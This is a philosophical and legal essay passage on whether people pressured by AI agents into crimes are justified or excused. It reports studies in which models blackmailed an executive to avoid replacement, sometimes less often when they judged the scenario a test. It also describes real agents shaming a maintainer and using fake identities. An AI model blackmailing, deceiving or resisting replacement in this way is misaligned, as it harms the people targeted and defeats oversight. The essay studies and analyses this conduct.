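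Anderson disagrees. He argues that the criminal law coerces everyone, including the many people who would never have stolen anything. He also thinks it odd to make coercion depend on the victim's mood. He is right if the question is what the AI did, because a blackmailer is no better for having picked someone who was going to comply anyway. But to judge the helper we need to know why the helper acted, so the majority view is better here. The contractor wanted to quit before the threat arrived, which is good evidence that they stayed because of the threat.

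A bluff can still coerce. If the contractor stayed because they reasonably but wrongly believed the agent had the messages, they are in the same position as someone who hands a wallet to a robber with an unloaded gun.

### Evidence that AI systems press people

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the best-known experiments on AI blackmail in 2025. Its researchers had 16 models from several developers read a fictional company's email and let them send messages without approval. The emails showed that the company would replace the model later that day, and that Kyle, the executive behind the decision, was having an affair. The researchers wrote the emails to make blackmail look like the only way to avoid replacement. For instance, colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, and the chief executive could not be reached.

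In the main version, the model also had instructions to serve American interests, a goal that the company was abandoning. In another version, it had no such goal and faced only replacement by a better model. The researchers ran each version 100 times per model. The table gives the share of runs in which each of six models resorted to blackmail.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goal | Replacement only |
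|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |

When the researchers removed both the replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent. Some threats were explicit and others were veiled. Claude Sonnet 3.6, for example, urged Kyle to reconsider and hinted at personal consequences. A veiled threat also satisfies Nozick's conditions for coercion if the victim understands it.

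These rates don't show how often an AI would blackmail someone in ordinary use. Anthropic had repeatedly revised the scenario to make its own models misbehave, and in 2025 it knew of no cases of such blackmail outside experiments. The rates also don't show whether people would give in, because Kyle was fictional. The models may have suspected that the scenario wasn't real. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real, it used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was in a test.

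Newer Claude models do much better. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) revisits the problem, and The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test. Anthropic trained these models on stories in which AI characters in similar situations refuse to do wrong and explain why. This is progress, but models trained on such stories may do better on this test than in situations that don't resemble it. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, as Claude Opus 4 seemed to. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic regards the problem as unsolved. Anthropic also describes other failures in later simulations, such as agents altering records or coaching a human proxy.

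The clearest case outside the laboratory is that of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts. In February 2026 an AI agent submitted a small improvement to the code. Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions and he had set this task aside for beginners. Willison (2026) records that the agent replied with a link to a blog post in which it accused him of prejudice. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh calls this an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. He estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side.

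This was probably not coercion. The agent attacked Shambaugh without first telling him what would happen if he refused, and he did not give in. If he had taken a second look and accepted the code because it was good, that would not have been coercion either. But the post could make later threats more effective. Anderson observes that coercers often draw on the reputation of others who have carried out similar threats. After February 2026, a programmer who is told "accept this or I will write about you" has more reason to believe it.

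In the third case, which AISI reported in August 2026, an agent used invented identities to press a software maintainer, who refused. AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone and thinks the deception was a by-product of the agent pursuing its task. AISI describes social pressure rather than a threat of harm. Some theorists think such pressure can be coercive, for example when a family expects someone to donate a kidney to a relative, but a maintainer who annoys a few strangers by refusing has much less to lose. If the maintainer had given in, deception would have been a better plea than coercion.

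These cases show that AI agents sometimes pressure people without being told to. No one in them gave in, so the contractor's month 2 remains hypothetical.

### Whether a machine can coerce

According to Kiener, almost all theorists think only a person or a group of people can coerce someone. A flood may force a farmer to abandon his cattle, but it does not coerce him. Garnett explains why: "One cannot be subject to a non-existent will." If an AI has no will, nobody coerced the contractor in month 2, even though they were in danger.

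Sometimes people use an AI to make a threat. A gang that blackmails someone through an AI agent is doing the coercing itself, as it would be if it sent the threat by letter. Discussing the AISI case in Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warns that talk of an AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions that made its behaviour possible. But making a threat possible is different from making the threat. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the man who ran the agent that attacked Shambaugh came forward anonymously and said that he had neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared. He had an obvious reason to play down his part, but if he was telling the truth, no human intended to put pressure on Shambaugh.

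An AI agent of that kind is unlike either a person or a flood, but Garnett's account may allow for coercers that are not individual people. In a footnote about capitalism, he says that if social classes can be quasi-agents with something like wills of their own, then on his account capitalists as a class may coerce workers. An AI agent seems at least as good a candidate as a social class, since it can single out one person and write to them.

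Someone can also coerce another person without being to blame for it. A man having a psychotic episode who holds a knife to a driver's throat and demands the car is coercing the driver, even if he is too ill to be responsible. So an AI could coerce people without meeting List's conditions for moral responsibility. It would only need to be an agent in his more basic sense.

The Anthropic experiments are fairly good evidence that some models meet this lower standard. These models used blackmail when it would help them avoid replacement or pursue their goal, but not in control runs where they had nothing to gain. Many also wrote out the advantages and disadvantages of blackmail before choosing it. Even if that written reasoning did not produce the behaviour, the comparison with the control runs is still evidence. A sceptic can reply that the models were only playing the villain in a familiar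 kind of story. That objection matters for whether they had feelings or deserved blame, but it matters much less to the person who receives the threat, if the system chooses its words to get that person to comply and can do what it says.

Wertheimer's wrongfulness test is harder for an AI's threats to meet. If an AI has no moral duties, it can't violate anyone's rights, and its threats can't be wrongful as a person's can. Under a strict application of the test, the contractor's complaint of coercion would be weaker the less capable the blackmailer was of doing wrong. That is hard to accept, because the contractor faces the same loss either way. Anderson's account avoids this result because it depends only on the coercer's power and how the coercer uses it. He was writing about people, but his main points carry over to an AI that has aims and the power to hurt someone.

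### Coercion or a dangerous circumstance

Someone who is not convinced that the pressure was coercion could treat the agent as a hazard, like a flood or a fallen power line. The contractor could still plead the danger as a defence, because people also do wrong to escape natural dangers, and courts sometimes have to judge them. The stakes for the contractor and for the victims of the fraud are the same on either view.

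However, a coercer, unlike a flood, may respond to how we treat people who give in. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry explains that if we readily excuse them, giving in becomes more reasonable and threats become more worthwhile. If we are strict, fewer people may give in, and coercers have less reason to try. This applies to an AI if it chooses threats by how well it expects them to work. A lenient verdict on one contractor would make little difference, but a general rule that anyone may obey an AI blackmailer could make people much easier targets.

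The two views also differ on how much safety the contractor gets by giving in. A farmer who drives his cattle uphill has escaped the flood. Anderson notes that coercers choose their victims, look for weaknesses and raise their demands, and that giving in can strengthen their position. After month 2 the agent has evidence that the threat works, and it still has the messages. The contractor has at most delayed the harm, so they have a weaker reason to give in than someone who could permanently escape an equally serious natural danger.

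Calling the agent a hazard also leaves out how being in its power affects the contractor. Anderson thinks that being in another person's power is often more degrading than facing a natural danger, even when the coercer demands less than nature would. The contractor spends their days opening accounts for a purpose they have rejected, and must wonder what the agent will demand next. Serving a machine may not be degrading in the same way as serving a human bully, but the contractor loses much the same control over their own life.

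An AI's threat is therefore better treated as coercion when the AI uses it to control what the person does, and as a hazard when it doesn't. One can often tell which it is by asking whether the threat would have been different if the person had feared something else. A faulty program that sends every customer the same alarming message is a hazard, but the contractor's agent picked something this person wanted to hide and used it when they tried to leave.

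## When giving in is justified and when it is only excused

The agent's threat explains why the contractor went on opening accounts in month 2, but the contractor still chose to open them. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle called such acts "mixed". His example is a captain who throws the cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody would do that for its own sake, but any sensible captain would do it to save the crew. Aristotle thought such acts were more voluntary than involuntary, because at that moment the captain can either throw the cargo or keep it. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry on coercion, Aquinas likewise held that people who act from fear of violence still act voluntarily.

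Aristotle thought we praise some people who give in, because they accept something shameful for the sake of a great good, and pardon others, because they do wrong under a strain that would be too much for anyone. But he thought a person should die rather than do certain things, such as killing their own mother.

The first two ideas match the two pleas the contractor in month 2 could make. The contractor could claim a justification, that continuing was the lesser evil, or an excuse, that nobody could fairly have expected them to resist. Judges still disagree about whether a threat can excuse the worst acts.

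### The lesser evil

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes Jim, a traveller who arrives in a South American town just as soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. As a guest's privilege, their captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself. Otherwise, the soldiers will shoot all twenty. Jim cannot overpower the soldiers, and the villagers beg him to accept.

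Someone who judges acts only by their results will say that Jim obviously should shoot. Williams thought this was probably the right answer, but not an obvious one. In his view, each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and if Jim refuses, the captain, not Jim, has the villagers killed.

Jim has an unusually good case that his act is justified, because he gains nothing, the villager he shoots would have died anyway, and the villagers want him to do it. The contractor, by contrast, is protecting themselves in a way that harms strangers who never agreed to it.

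Suppose each new account costs the fraud's victims £15,000. If the private messages are merely embarrassing, those losses are clearly the greater evil, and the contractor isn't justified in opening even one account. But if a violent former partner would use the messages to find the contractor, opening an account may prevent a murder at the cost of money that someone can later repay. That is justified while the contractor has no safer way out, but not once they have had time to move or get police protection.

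Giving in also isn't justified just because it makes the total loss slightly smaller. A contractor who would lose £16,000 through exposure may not take £15,000 from a stranger to avoid that loss, because the misfortune was the contractor's to begin with.

### What nobody could be expected to resist

Harry Frankfurt, in *Coercion and Moral Responsibility* (1973), argues that a threat removes responsibility only if the person could not help giving in. The threat must make them want to escape the harm so strongly that they cannot resist, and they must act on that desire against their will. Someone who considers a threat and decides to comply is still responsible for complying, though we may think they decided well.

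Frankfurt also thought the source of the danger made no difference to how freely a person acts. He imagines a traveller at a fork in the road. In one version, someone threatens to start an avalanche if the traveller goes left. In another, the traveller sees that an avalanche will fall there naturally. If the fear of death is irresistible in both cases, the traveller is equally unfree. On this view, the contractor's excuse does not depend on whether an AI has a will of its own.

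But very few threats are irresistible, and an observer can rarely tell whether someone who gave in to fear could have resisted it. A contractor who thought the message over for an evening would have no excuse on Frankfurt's view, however frightening the message was.

American lawmakers have used a more forgiving standard. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-231* accepts that a person under threat acts voluntarily but holds that the law should not condemn what most people would do in the same position. The official commentary to the *Model Penal Code* adds that it would be hypocritical to hold defendants to a standard that judges could not meet themselves.

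This fits ordinary judgements better, but what most people would do can't be the whole test. In the best-known version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, 26 of 40 volunteers kept giving what they believed were dangerous electric shocks, up to the highest level, because an experimenter told them to go on. The fact that most of them did so hardly excuses it. A better test is how much resistance we can fairly ask for, given how bad the threatened harm is and how much damage the person would do by giving in.

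### The legal tests

The *Model Penal Code* is a model law that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many American states have partly adopted. Open Casebook's *Appendix* reprints its sections on duress and on choosing between evils. English courts recognise duress by threats, in which someone orders the defendant to commit a crime, and duress of circumstances, in which the defendant commits a crime to escape danger without being ordered to. As an example of the second, the Law Commission's *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025) describes someone who drives dangerously to get away from a gunman at a traffic light. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Defences* (2018), sets out the conditions for both. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, covers duress in article 31(1)(d), which the University of Nottingham's *Duress* reproduces.

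| Test | Danger required | Main further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code 2.09, duress | Unlawful force against anyone | A person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted, and the defendant did not recklessly get into the situation |
| Model Penal Code 3.02, choice of evils | Any harm or evil | The harm avoided is greater than the harm the law aims to prevent, and no other law excludes the defence |
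| English duress by threats | Death or serious injury to the defendant, close family, or someone the defendant is responsible for | The belief was reasonable, a sober person of reasonable firmness might have done the same, the danger was imminent, and there was no safe way out |
| English duress of circumstances | Death or serious injury | The same, except that nobody has to demand a crime |
| Rome Statute 31(1)(d) | Imminent death, or continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, to anyone | The person acts necessarily and reasonably, and does not intend a greater harm than the one avoided |

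The choice of evils is a justification. Section 2.09 and the English defences are excuses, and the crucial question in the CPS guidance is whether a reasonable person would have acted the same way. The Rome Statute combines the two ideas by requiring a grave threat and also comparing the harms.

Duress by threats in English law also requires that the person making the threat demanded the crime the defendant committed. In *R v Cole* (1994), a man robbed several building societies after a loan shark threatened him with violence unless he repaid a debt. He could not rely on duress by threats, because the loan shark had not told him to rob anyone. Someone who stole £5,000 because an AI threatened them for that sum would be in the same position if the AI had not told them to steal it.

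### Whether an AI's threat fits the wording

These tests were written with human coercers in mind. Section 2.09 doesn't explicitly require the coercer to be a person, but it does require "unlawful force", which the code defines roughly as force that is a crime or a civil wrong, or would be one but for a defence such as lack of mental capacity. The code's definition of a person covers human beings and, where relevant, companies and other associations. A strict court could reason that an AI is none of these, so it can't commit a crime or a civil wrong, and its force isn't unlawful.

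That would be a poor reading. The code counts an attack by someone too ill to be guilty as unlawful force because the victim did not have to put up with it. A victim does not have to put up with an attack by a machine either. If a court still disagreed, the helper could rely on section 3.02, which applies whatever the source of the danger.

English law has a similar fallback. In *R v Howe* (1987), Lord Hailsham said that duress arises from another person's wrongful threats and necessity from any other danger, but he thought this difference should not affect whether the defendant has a defence. An AI's death threat that did not count as duress by threats could therefore count as duress of circumstances. A gang's use of an AI to send its threat would not rule out duress either, because the Court of Appeal held in *R v Brandford and others* that a threat may reach the defendant indirectly.

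The Rome Statute is the easiest to apply. It covers threats "made by other persons" and those "constituted by other circumstances beyond that person's control". An AI's threat would fit the second description even if it did not fit the first.

### Threats of exposure

A helper's excuse is more likely to fail because of what the AI threatened to do. An AI that controls someone's car or insulin pump can threaten to kill them, but most software agents can only damage reputations, jobs and bank accounts.

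In *R v Valderrama-Vega* (1985), a man who had smuggled cocaine said he had faced death threats, money troubles and a threat to reveal his homosexuality. The Court of Appeal held that the money troubles and the threat of exposure would not have been enough alone, but that the jury could consider them together with the death threats. English courts have also refused to extend the defence of duress to serious psychological injury. Publishing someone's messages is not force under section 2.09 or bodily harm under the Rome Statute. It can count as an evil under section 3.02, but the harm from publication would then have to outweigh the harm to the fraud's victims.

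The contractor in month 2 therefore probably has no legal defence if the messages are only embarrassing. The contractor with a violent former partner has a stronger case, since publication could lead to serious injury, but would still have to show that the danger was imminent and that the police could not have dealt with it.

Limiting the duress defence to physical danger gives juries a fairly clear rule and excludes claims about fear of embarrassment, which are easy to invent. But the rule is a crude guide to blame. Some teenagers have killed themselves after strangers blackmailed them with intimate pictures, and many people would find such a threat harder to resist than a threat to break their arm. A contractor blackmailed with intimate pictures is much less to blame than one who wants to hide some rude jokes. A court would probably convict both, but it could give the first a lighter sentence.

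English law is also hard on timid people. A jury deciding whether a person of reasonable firmness would have given in may take account of the defendant's age, sex, pregnancy, serious disability and recognised mental illness, but not low intelligence or a general tendency to give in. This is a particular problem if an AI chooses its victims because they are easy to frighten. Even if a court can't expect less of such people, we should when we judge them morally.

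### Killing an innocent person

English law does not allow duress as a defence to murder. The House of Lords, then the highest court, set this rule in *R v Howe*. e-lawresources' *R v Howe & Bannister [1987] 2 WLR 568 House of Lords* describes how Howe, Bannister and a third young man, Bailey, acted on the orders of Murray, who was 35. At a public lavatory, Howe and Bannister beat a 17-year-old after Murray threatened them with similar treatment if they refused, and Bailey strangled him. The next night Howe and Bannister strangled a 19-year-old themselves. The judges rejected the defence both for people who kill and for those who help them.

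Their decision overruled *DPP for Northern Ireland v Lynch* (1975), a case closer to the situation of most helpers. Lynch said he had driven IRA gunmen to the place where they shot a policeman because he feared they would kill him if he refused. The Lords had held by three to two that someone in his position could plead duress.

Duress is normally an excuse, and a person can have an excuse without having chosen the lesser evil. In *Howe*, Lord Hailsham said that a reasonable man might reflect that an innocent life is at least as valuable as his own, so someone who kills to save himself "cannot claim that he is choosing the lesser of two evils". This is a good answer to a person who pleads justification, but it doesn't rule out an excuse. If a technician disconnects a patient's ventilator because an AI has control of his daughter's insulin pump, he has no right to choose his daughter over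 the patient, but many people would still find it hard to blame him.

The rule also has an odd result. Duress is a defence to conspiracy to murder, so a person may have a defence for agreeing to a killing but lose it if they help to carry it out. In 2006 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended making duress a full defence to murder when the threat was of death or life-threatening harm. It argued that the law should not stigmatise someone who did what an ordinary person of reasonable fortitude might have done. Because a claim of duress is easy to invent, the Commission would have required defendants to prove it.

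The legal scholar Jonathan Rogers objected that people who kill intentionally under threat decide that one innocent life is worth more than another, which they have no right to do. He preferred a conviction for a lesser form of murder, which would leave the judge free to choose the sentence. The government did not adopt the proposal. According to *Law of homicide*, the Law Commission is reviewing the subject again and expects to consult on defences in summer 2027.

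International judges faced a harder case with Dražen Erdemović, a young soldier in the Bosnian Serb army. On 16 July 1995, after the fall of Srebrenica, his unit shot unarmed Muslim men at the Branjevo farm. The ICTY (1997), the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, put the number of dead at about 1,200. Erdemović said that when he refused to take part, his commander told him he could line up with the victims and die too. He recalled killing about 70 people (International Crimes Database, *The Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović*).

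Erdemović pleaded guilty to a crime against humanity, and in November 1996 the tribunal sentenced him to ten years in prison. On appeal, the judges split three to two. As IWPR reported, Judges McDonald, Vohrah and Li held that duress could not be a complete defence for a soldier who had killed innocent people. McDonald and Vohrah relied partly on the need to protect civilians in war, and accepted duress only as a reason for a lighter sentence.

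Judges Cassese and Stephen dissented. Cassese would have allowed the defence under strict conditions: a severe threat to life or limb, no adequate means of escape, a crime not disproportionate to the threat, and a defendant who had not brought the situation on himself. He thought a killer could meet the proportionality condition if the victims were going to die whatever he did. Lubaale (2025), in *The Defence Of Duress Inconsistent International Criminal Court Rulings*, notes that Cassese also accused his colleagues of violating the principle that courts may punish people only under existing law.

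If Erdemović's account is true, refusing would have saved nobody and added his own death to the others. His victims, like Jim's, would have died anyway, but Jim saves nineteen villagers by shooting, whereas Erdemović saved only himself. He therefore has a weaker case than Jim for a justification but a strong case for an excuse, and Cassese had the better argument about blame. The majority's concern for civilians is a better reason to be strict with soldiers, who have accepted some risk of death as part of their job, than with a civilian threatened by an AI.

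The majority also found that Erdemović had not properly understood his plea, so he pleaded guilty again, this time to a war crime. In March 1998 the tribunal sentenced him to five years. ICTY's *Case Information Sheet* records that the tribunal counted his time in custody since March 1996 and granted him early release in August 1999, when he had served less than three and a half years.

The Rome Statute, which governments adopted a few months after Erdemović's final sentence, does not exclude killing from the defence of duress. It leaves open how to count the harm. A defendant like Erdemović intended about 70 deaths to avoid one, which looks like a greater harm, but he could reply that the 70 would have died anyway.

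### Ways out and earlier mistakes

Even a serious threat does not excuse someone who could safely have escaped it, or who chose to work with dangerous people. The leading English case on both points is *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005), decided by the House of Lords. Hasan had worked as a driver and minder for a woman who ran an escort agency. Her boyfriend, Sullivan, had a reputation for violence and, according to Hasan, boasted of three murders. Hasan said that Sullivan and another man ambushed him in January 2000 and threatened to harm him and his family unless he burgled a house. He broke in with a knife but failed to open the safe.

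The trial judge told the jury to consider whether threats drove Hasan to act and whether a reasonable person of his age and background would have given in. They also had to consider whether he could have avoided the burglary without harm to his family, and whether he had voluntarily put himself where he knew threats were likely. The jury convicted him, and he received nine years. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, but the Lords restored it.

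Lord Bingham said that a defendant who did not expect the threat to be carried out immediately, or almost immediately, could usually have gone to the police. The defendant in *R v Batchelor* (2013) had two and a half years to do so. The Court of Appeal had earlier been more generous to defendants in *R v Abdul-Hussain* (1998), about men who hijacked a plane because they feared being sent to Iraq. Its rule, as quoted by Garden Court Chambers, was that the danger must be imminent, but the court added that Anne Frank could have pleaded duress if she had stolen a car to escape from Amsterdam before the Gestapo knocked.

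Going to the police is more complicated when the threat comes from an AI. If the agent can read the contractor's phone and email, it may learn of any report made through them, so the contractor should go to a police station without the phone. Officers can protect the contractor from a violent former partner, but they may be unable to stop the agent from publishing the messages if it has copied them to several servers. A contractor who fears only exposure may do better to tell family and friends before the agent does, which would weaken the threat. Telling them may be painful, but someone threatened with a gun does not have that option.

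The Lords held that people lose the defence of duress if they associate with criminals and foresaw, or should have foreseen, a risk of threats of violence. This applies even if they did not foresee what crime the threats would make them commit, as e-lawresources' *R v Hasan [2005] 2 WLR 709 House of Lords* explains. Lady Hale worried that this might be unfair to victims of domestic abuse. A woman who lives with a violent husband knows that he may force her to do things, but Lady Hale thought the woman should still be able to use the defence if he forces her to commit a crime.

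A contractor who honestly believed in month 1 that the business was lawful did not knowingly expose themselves to the month 2 threat, so the earlier work does not count against them. But by month 4 they have chosen to keep working for an agent they know is a blackmailer. If the agent makes a new threat in month 5, the contractor has a much weaker excuse for giving in. If that threat is of violence they should have foreseen, English law would allow them no defence.

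### Whether giving in invites more threats

Excusing people who give in can make threats more worthwhile, a risk that doesn't arise with natural dangers such as floods. Lord Simon, who dissented in *Lynch*, warned that a defence of duress might become a charter for terrorists, gang leaders and kidnappers. Some evidence suggests that concessions do encourage threats. Brandt, George and Sandler estimated in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016) that terrorists' successes in negotiations led to 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries.

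An AI might learn even faster which threats work, because copies of a system can share what they learn. But it can also send threats with almost no effort. If it threatens a thousand people and only five give in, it may still have a reason to continue, so one more refusal would hardly discourage it.

Before a threat arrives, people have a good reason to be known for refusing, because a blackmailer who expects a refusal may not bother to threaten them. It is less clear whether they should refuse once they have been threatened. The contractor can no longer prevent the threat, and refusing now will probably lead to exposure. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational to become someone who ignores threats even if it is not rational to ignore a particular threat. David Gauthier disagreed in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), arguing that if it is rational to adopt a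 policy, it is rational to stick to it when the time comes.

Some decision theorists make an argument like Gauthier's about agents that are good at predicting people. If the agent threatens only those it expects to give in, people who would refuse are less likely to be threatened, and that seems to be a reason to refuse. But this is little help to the contractor once the agent has made the threat, whether because it predicted wrongly or because it threatened regardless. Parfit seems to be right as far as the contractor's own interests go.

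However, the moral argument doesn't depend on the contractor's interests, because refusing may protect the next person and the contractor has benefited from other people's refusals. So someone already under threat has a reason to hold out, but it has to be weighed against other reasons. It is weak for one unknown contractor and strong for a head of government whose response many people will notice. It doesn't require anyone to die rather than open a bank account, but it makes giving in to a threat of embarrassment even harder to justify.

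The argument has less force against an excuse. Kant pointed out that the law can't deter a shipwrecked man from pushing someone else off a plank, because execution later is less frightening than drowning now. Harsh sentences would similarly do little to make people resist an AI that has threatened to kill them.

In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984), the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen suggests that the law could tell the public not to give in, while judges quietly excused those who did. This works only if people don't hear about the judges' leniency. An AI can read every published judgment, so it would be hard to hide that leniency from the party who most needs to believe the rule is firm.

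### Roko's basilisk

In 2010 a user called Roko posted an extreme AI threat on the forum LessWrong. He imagined a future superintelligence that mostly wants to help humanity. Since more people would die with each day of delay, it might want people in the past to have worked harder to create it. It might therefore punish those who knew it was possible and did not help, perhaps by torturing simulated copies of them. Anyone who read the argument would then have a reason to start helping. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, which made it famous as "Roko's basilisk". He has since said he did not accept the argument.

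There are good reasons to think the threat is empty. By the time the AI exists, people will already have helped or not, so punishing them would use up resources and change nothing. Defenders of Roko's argument reply that the AI might punish people anyway if they could predict that it would, because the prediction would have influenced them. But nobody can predict a superintelligence's choices in the necessary detail. And if people ignore the threat, the AI gains nothing by planning to carry it out.

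Someone who takes the idea seriously still cannot tell which AI to please. A future system might just as easily punish those who helped build it, or reward those who tried to stop it. Because there is no reason to think one of these outcomes more likely than another, the imagined punishments give no reason to help any of these AIs. It is also doubtful that people should fear the torture of a copy as much as their own.

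The basilisk does not exist and has sent no message, so it has never threatened anybody. The argument that giving in encourages threats is therefore strongest here, because refusing does no harm and no victim is already facing a choice. Someone who builds a dangerous AI out of fear of the basilisk has no justification, and no legal defence, because the danger is not imminent and a reasonable person would not believe in it. At most, a person with severe anxiety who could not put the idea out of their mind might have a partial excuse, as with the delusions discussed earlier.

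### What an excused helper still owes

A person who has an excuse, or even a justification, may still have duties to those they harmed. A hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard should pay for the door. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the ship damaged the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court thought the crew had acted properly but made the ship's owners pay for the damage. The *Model Penal Code* likewise provides that a justification in criminal law does not take away anyone's right to sue (Open Casebook).

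The contractor's most urgent duty is to tell the bank and the police which accounts are false, as soon as it is reasonably safe, so that they can freeze any remaining money. The contractor should also describe how the agent made its threat, because that may help others it approaches. Both are worth doing even if the contractor could not have been expected to resist. Erdemović did something similar when he told journalists about the killings at Branjevo. Prosecutors had not known about them, and the tribunal counted his confession and later cooperation in his favour.

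It would be unfair to make a frightened helper repay everything the AI took. But the contractor should at least give back what they were paid for the accounts they opened under threat, since being excused for helping with a fraud doesn't entitle them to profit from it. They can also give evidence in any claims and help victims trace their money.

A threat excuses someone only while it lasts. If the threat has gone by month 4 and the contractor still says nothing, the silence is a new wrong that the blackmail in month 2 does not excuse. The blackmail also does not excuse the silence of someone who could have warned the bank anonymously in month 2 without any risk, even if they could not yet stop working for the agent.

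Williams also thought that people should feel a particular kind of regret, which he called agent-regret, about harm they have caused without fault. His example in *Moral Luck* (1976) is a lorry driver who runs over a child. Anyone who saw the accident would regret it, but the driver will feel worse because he did it. His friends will rightly tell him that he isn't to blame, but we would think less of a driver who accepted this too easily.

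The driver may know that he isn't guilty and still want to do something for the child's family, so his feeling need not be misplaced guilt. A contractor who gave in to a terrifying threat could feel the same about someone who lost their savings as a result. Friends should not encourage the contractor to feel guilty, but they would be equally wrong to say that the loss had nothing to do with the contractor.

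## Telling a coerced helper from one who endorses the AI's aims

In month 2 the contractor opens accounts because of a threat, and by month 6 they are recruiting other people for the same agent. They have changed sides only if they endorse the agent's aim and would now serve it without threat or payment. The recruiting suggests this, but an assessor can't observe it directly. Helpers' own statements may mislead, since someone acting out of fear has a reason to sound loyal while the AI is listening, and those who helped willingly may later claim they were frightened to avoid blame.

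### Identifying with a desire

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) contains the best-known account of what makes a motive a person's own. Frankfurt noticed that people have desires about their desires. Two addicts may crave and take the same drug, but one hates the craving and wishes his desire to stay clean would win, while the other is glad of the craving and would try to restore it if it faded. In Frankfurt's terms, the second addict identifies with the desire that moves him and the first doesn't.

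A contractor who opens accounts out of fear, and wishes they were braver, resembles the unwilling addict. By month 4, the contractor may be content to be someone who works for money. They identify with their desire for pay but may not care what the agent wants, so identifying with a desire is not enough for endorsement. To endorse the agent's aim, they would have to want that aim to succeed and be content to act on that desire.

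Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is only another desire, so it is unclear why it should represent the person better than the first one. He thought we should look instead at what the person judges worth doing. Frankfurt later replied that the series of desires about desires can stop when someone is satisfied with their motives and has no wish to change them. Both views imply that a slogan repeated in a panic is poor evidence that someone endorses the AI's aims. It is better to ask what the person would still defend after a calm week away from the AI.

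A harder case is a person who is under threat but would have helped anyway. Suppose an engineer believes that AI should rule the world. An agent that doesn't know this threatens to kill her unless she unlocks a server room. She unlocks it, but she would have done the same if the agent had only asked.

Frankfurt discussed people like her in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). In his example, a man decides to do something for his own reasons, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If the threat overwhelms him and he acts only from fear, his earlier decision doesn't make him responsible for the act. If he notices the threat but acts on his earlier decision, he is fully responsible, even though he had no acceptable alternative.

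If the engineer acted from conviction, the threat is no excuse. If she acted only from terror, she acted under duress despite her beliefs. Those beliefs are a good reason not to give her the keys again, but it would be unfair to blame her for what she would have done without the threat. She may also have had both motives, each strong enough by itself. Frankfurt's willing addict is in that position, because his addiction would have made him take the drug anyway, and Frankfurt still holds him responsible. An outsider can seldom tell which of these happened, so the best evidence is usually how she behaved before and after the threat.

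### Collaboration and collaborationism

Historians of occupied Europe have made similar judgements about whole governments. According to EHNE, an online encyclopaedia of European history, in 1968 Stanley Hoffmann distinguished two forms of collaboration with Nazi Germany. The first, "state collaboration", rested on necessity, as when the Vichy government, which took power in France after the defeat of 1940, worked with the Germans to maintain order and keep the economy going. Individuals chose the second, "collaborationism", because they agreed with the Nazis.

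Someone who endorses an AI's aim is like a collaborationist in Hoffmann's sense. But his other category, state collaboration, is broader than coercion, because he thought it could be voluntary. Robert Paxton used German records in *Vichy France* (1972) to show that Vichy often offered more than the Germans had asked for. Vichy's first law excluding Jews from public posts, in October 1940, was a French initiative. Someone helping an AI can likewise do some tasks out of necessity and use others to pursue their own ends.

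Jean-Paul Sartre's essay *What Is a Collaborator?* (1945) is mainly about people who collaborated with the Germans out of conviction. He thought they came largely from the margins of French politics and society, and hoped German power would give them a position they could not win at home. He also thought they took a German victory for granted and concluded that they ought to accept it. Hannah Arendt, a German-Jewish philosopher who fled Germany in 1933, had seen something similar among her friends. In her 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, she recalls their eagerness "not to miss the train of History".

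Sartre's portrait is unreliable in places. His description of collaborators as feminine is prejudice, and not everyone who served the Vichy regime was socially marginal. In *L'épuration en France*, the historian Marc Bergère counts 209 prefects and 400 magistrates among the officials punished after the war, although many of them may have served Vichy without sharing Nazi beliefs.

Sartre's point about inevitability is more useful. People may help an AI because they think it will win anyway, while still dreading the result. They endorse its aim only if they also want it to win, perhaps because they have come to think that whoever wins must be right.

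### Whether outsiders may judge

Primo Levi, an Italian chemist who survived Auschwitz, was wary of judging prisoners who helped run the camp. He placed them in a "grey zone" between victims and perpetrators. As Brown (2013) describes in *La “Zona Grigia”*, they included Kapos, who supervised other prisoners and often beat them, and the Sonderkommandos, Jewish prisoners whom the SS forced to work at the gas chambers and crematoria.

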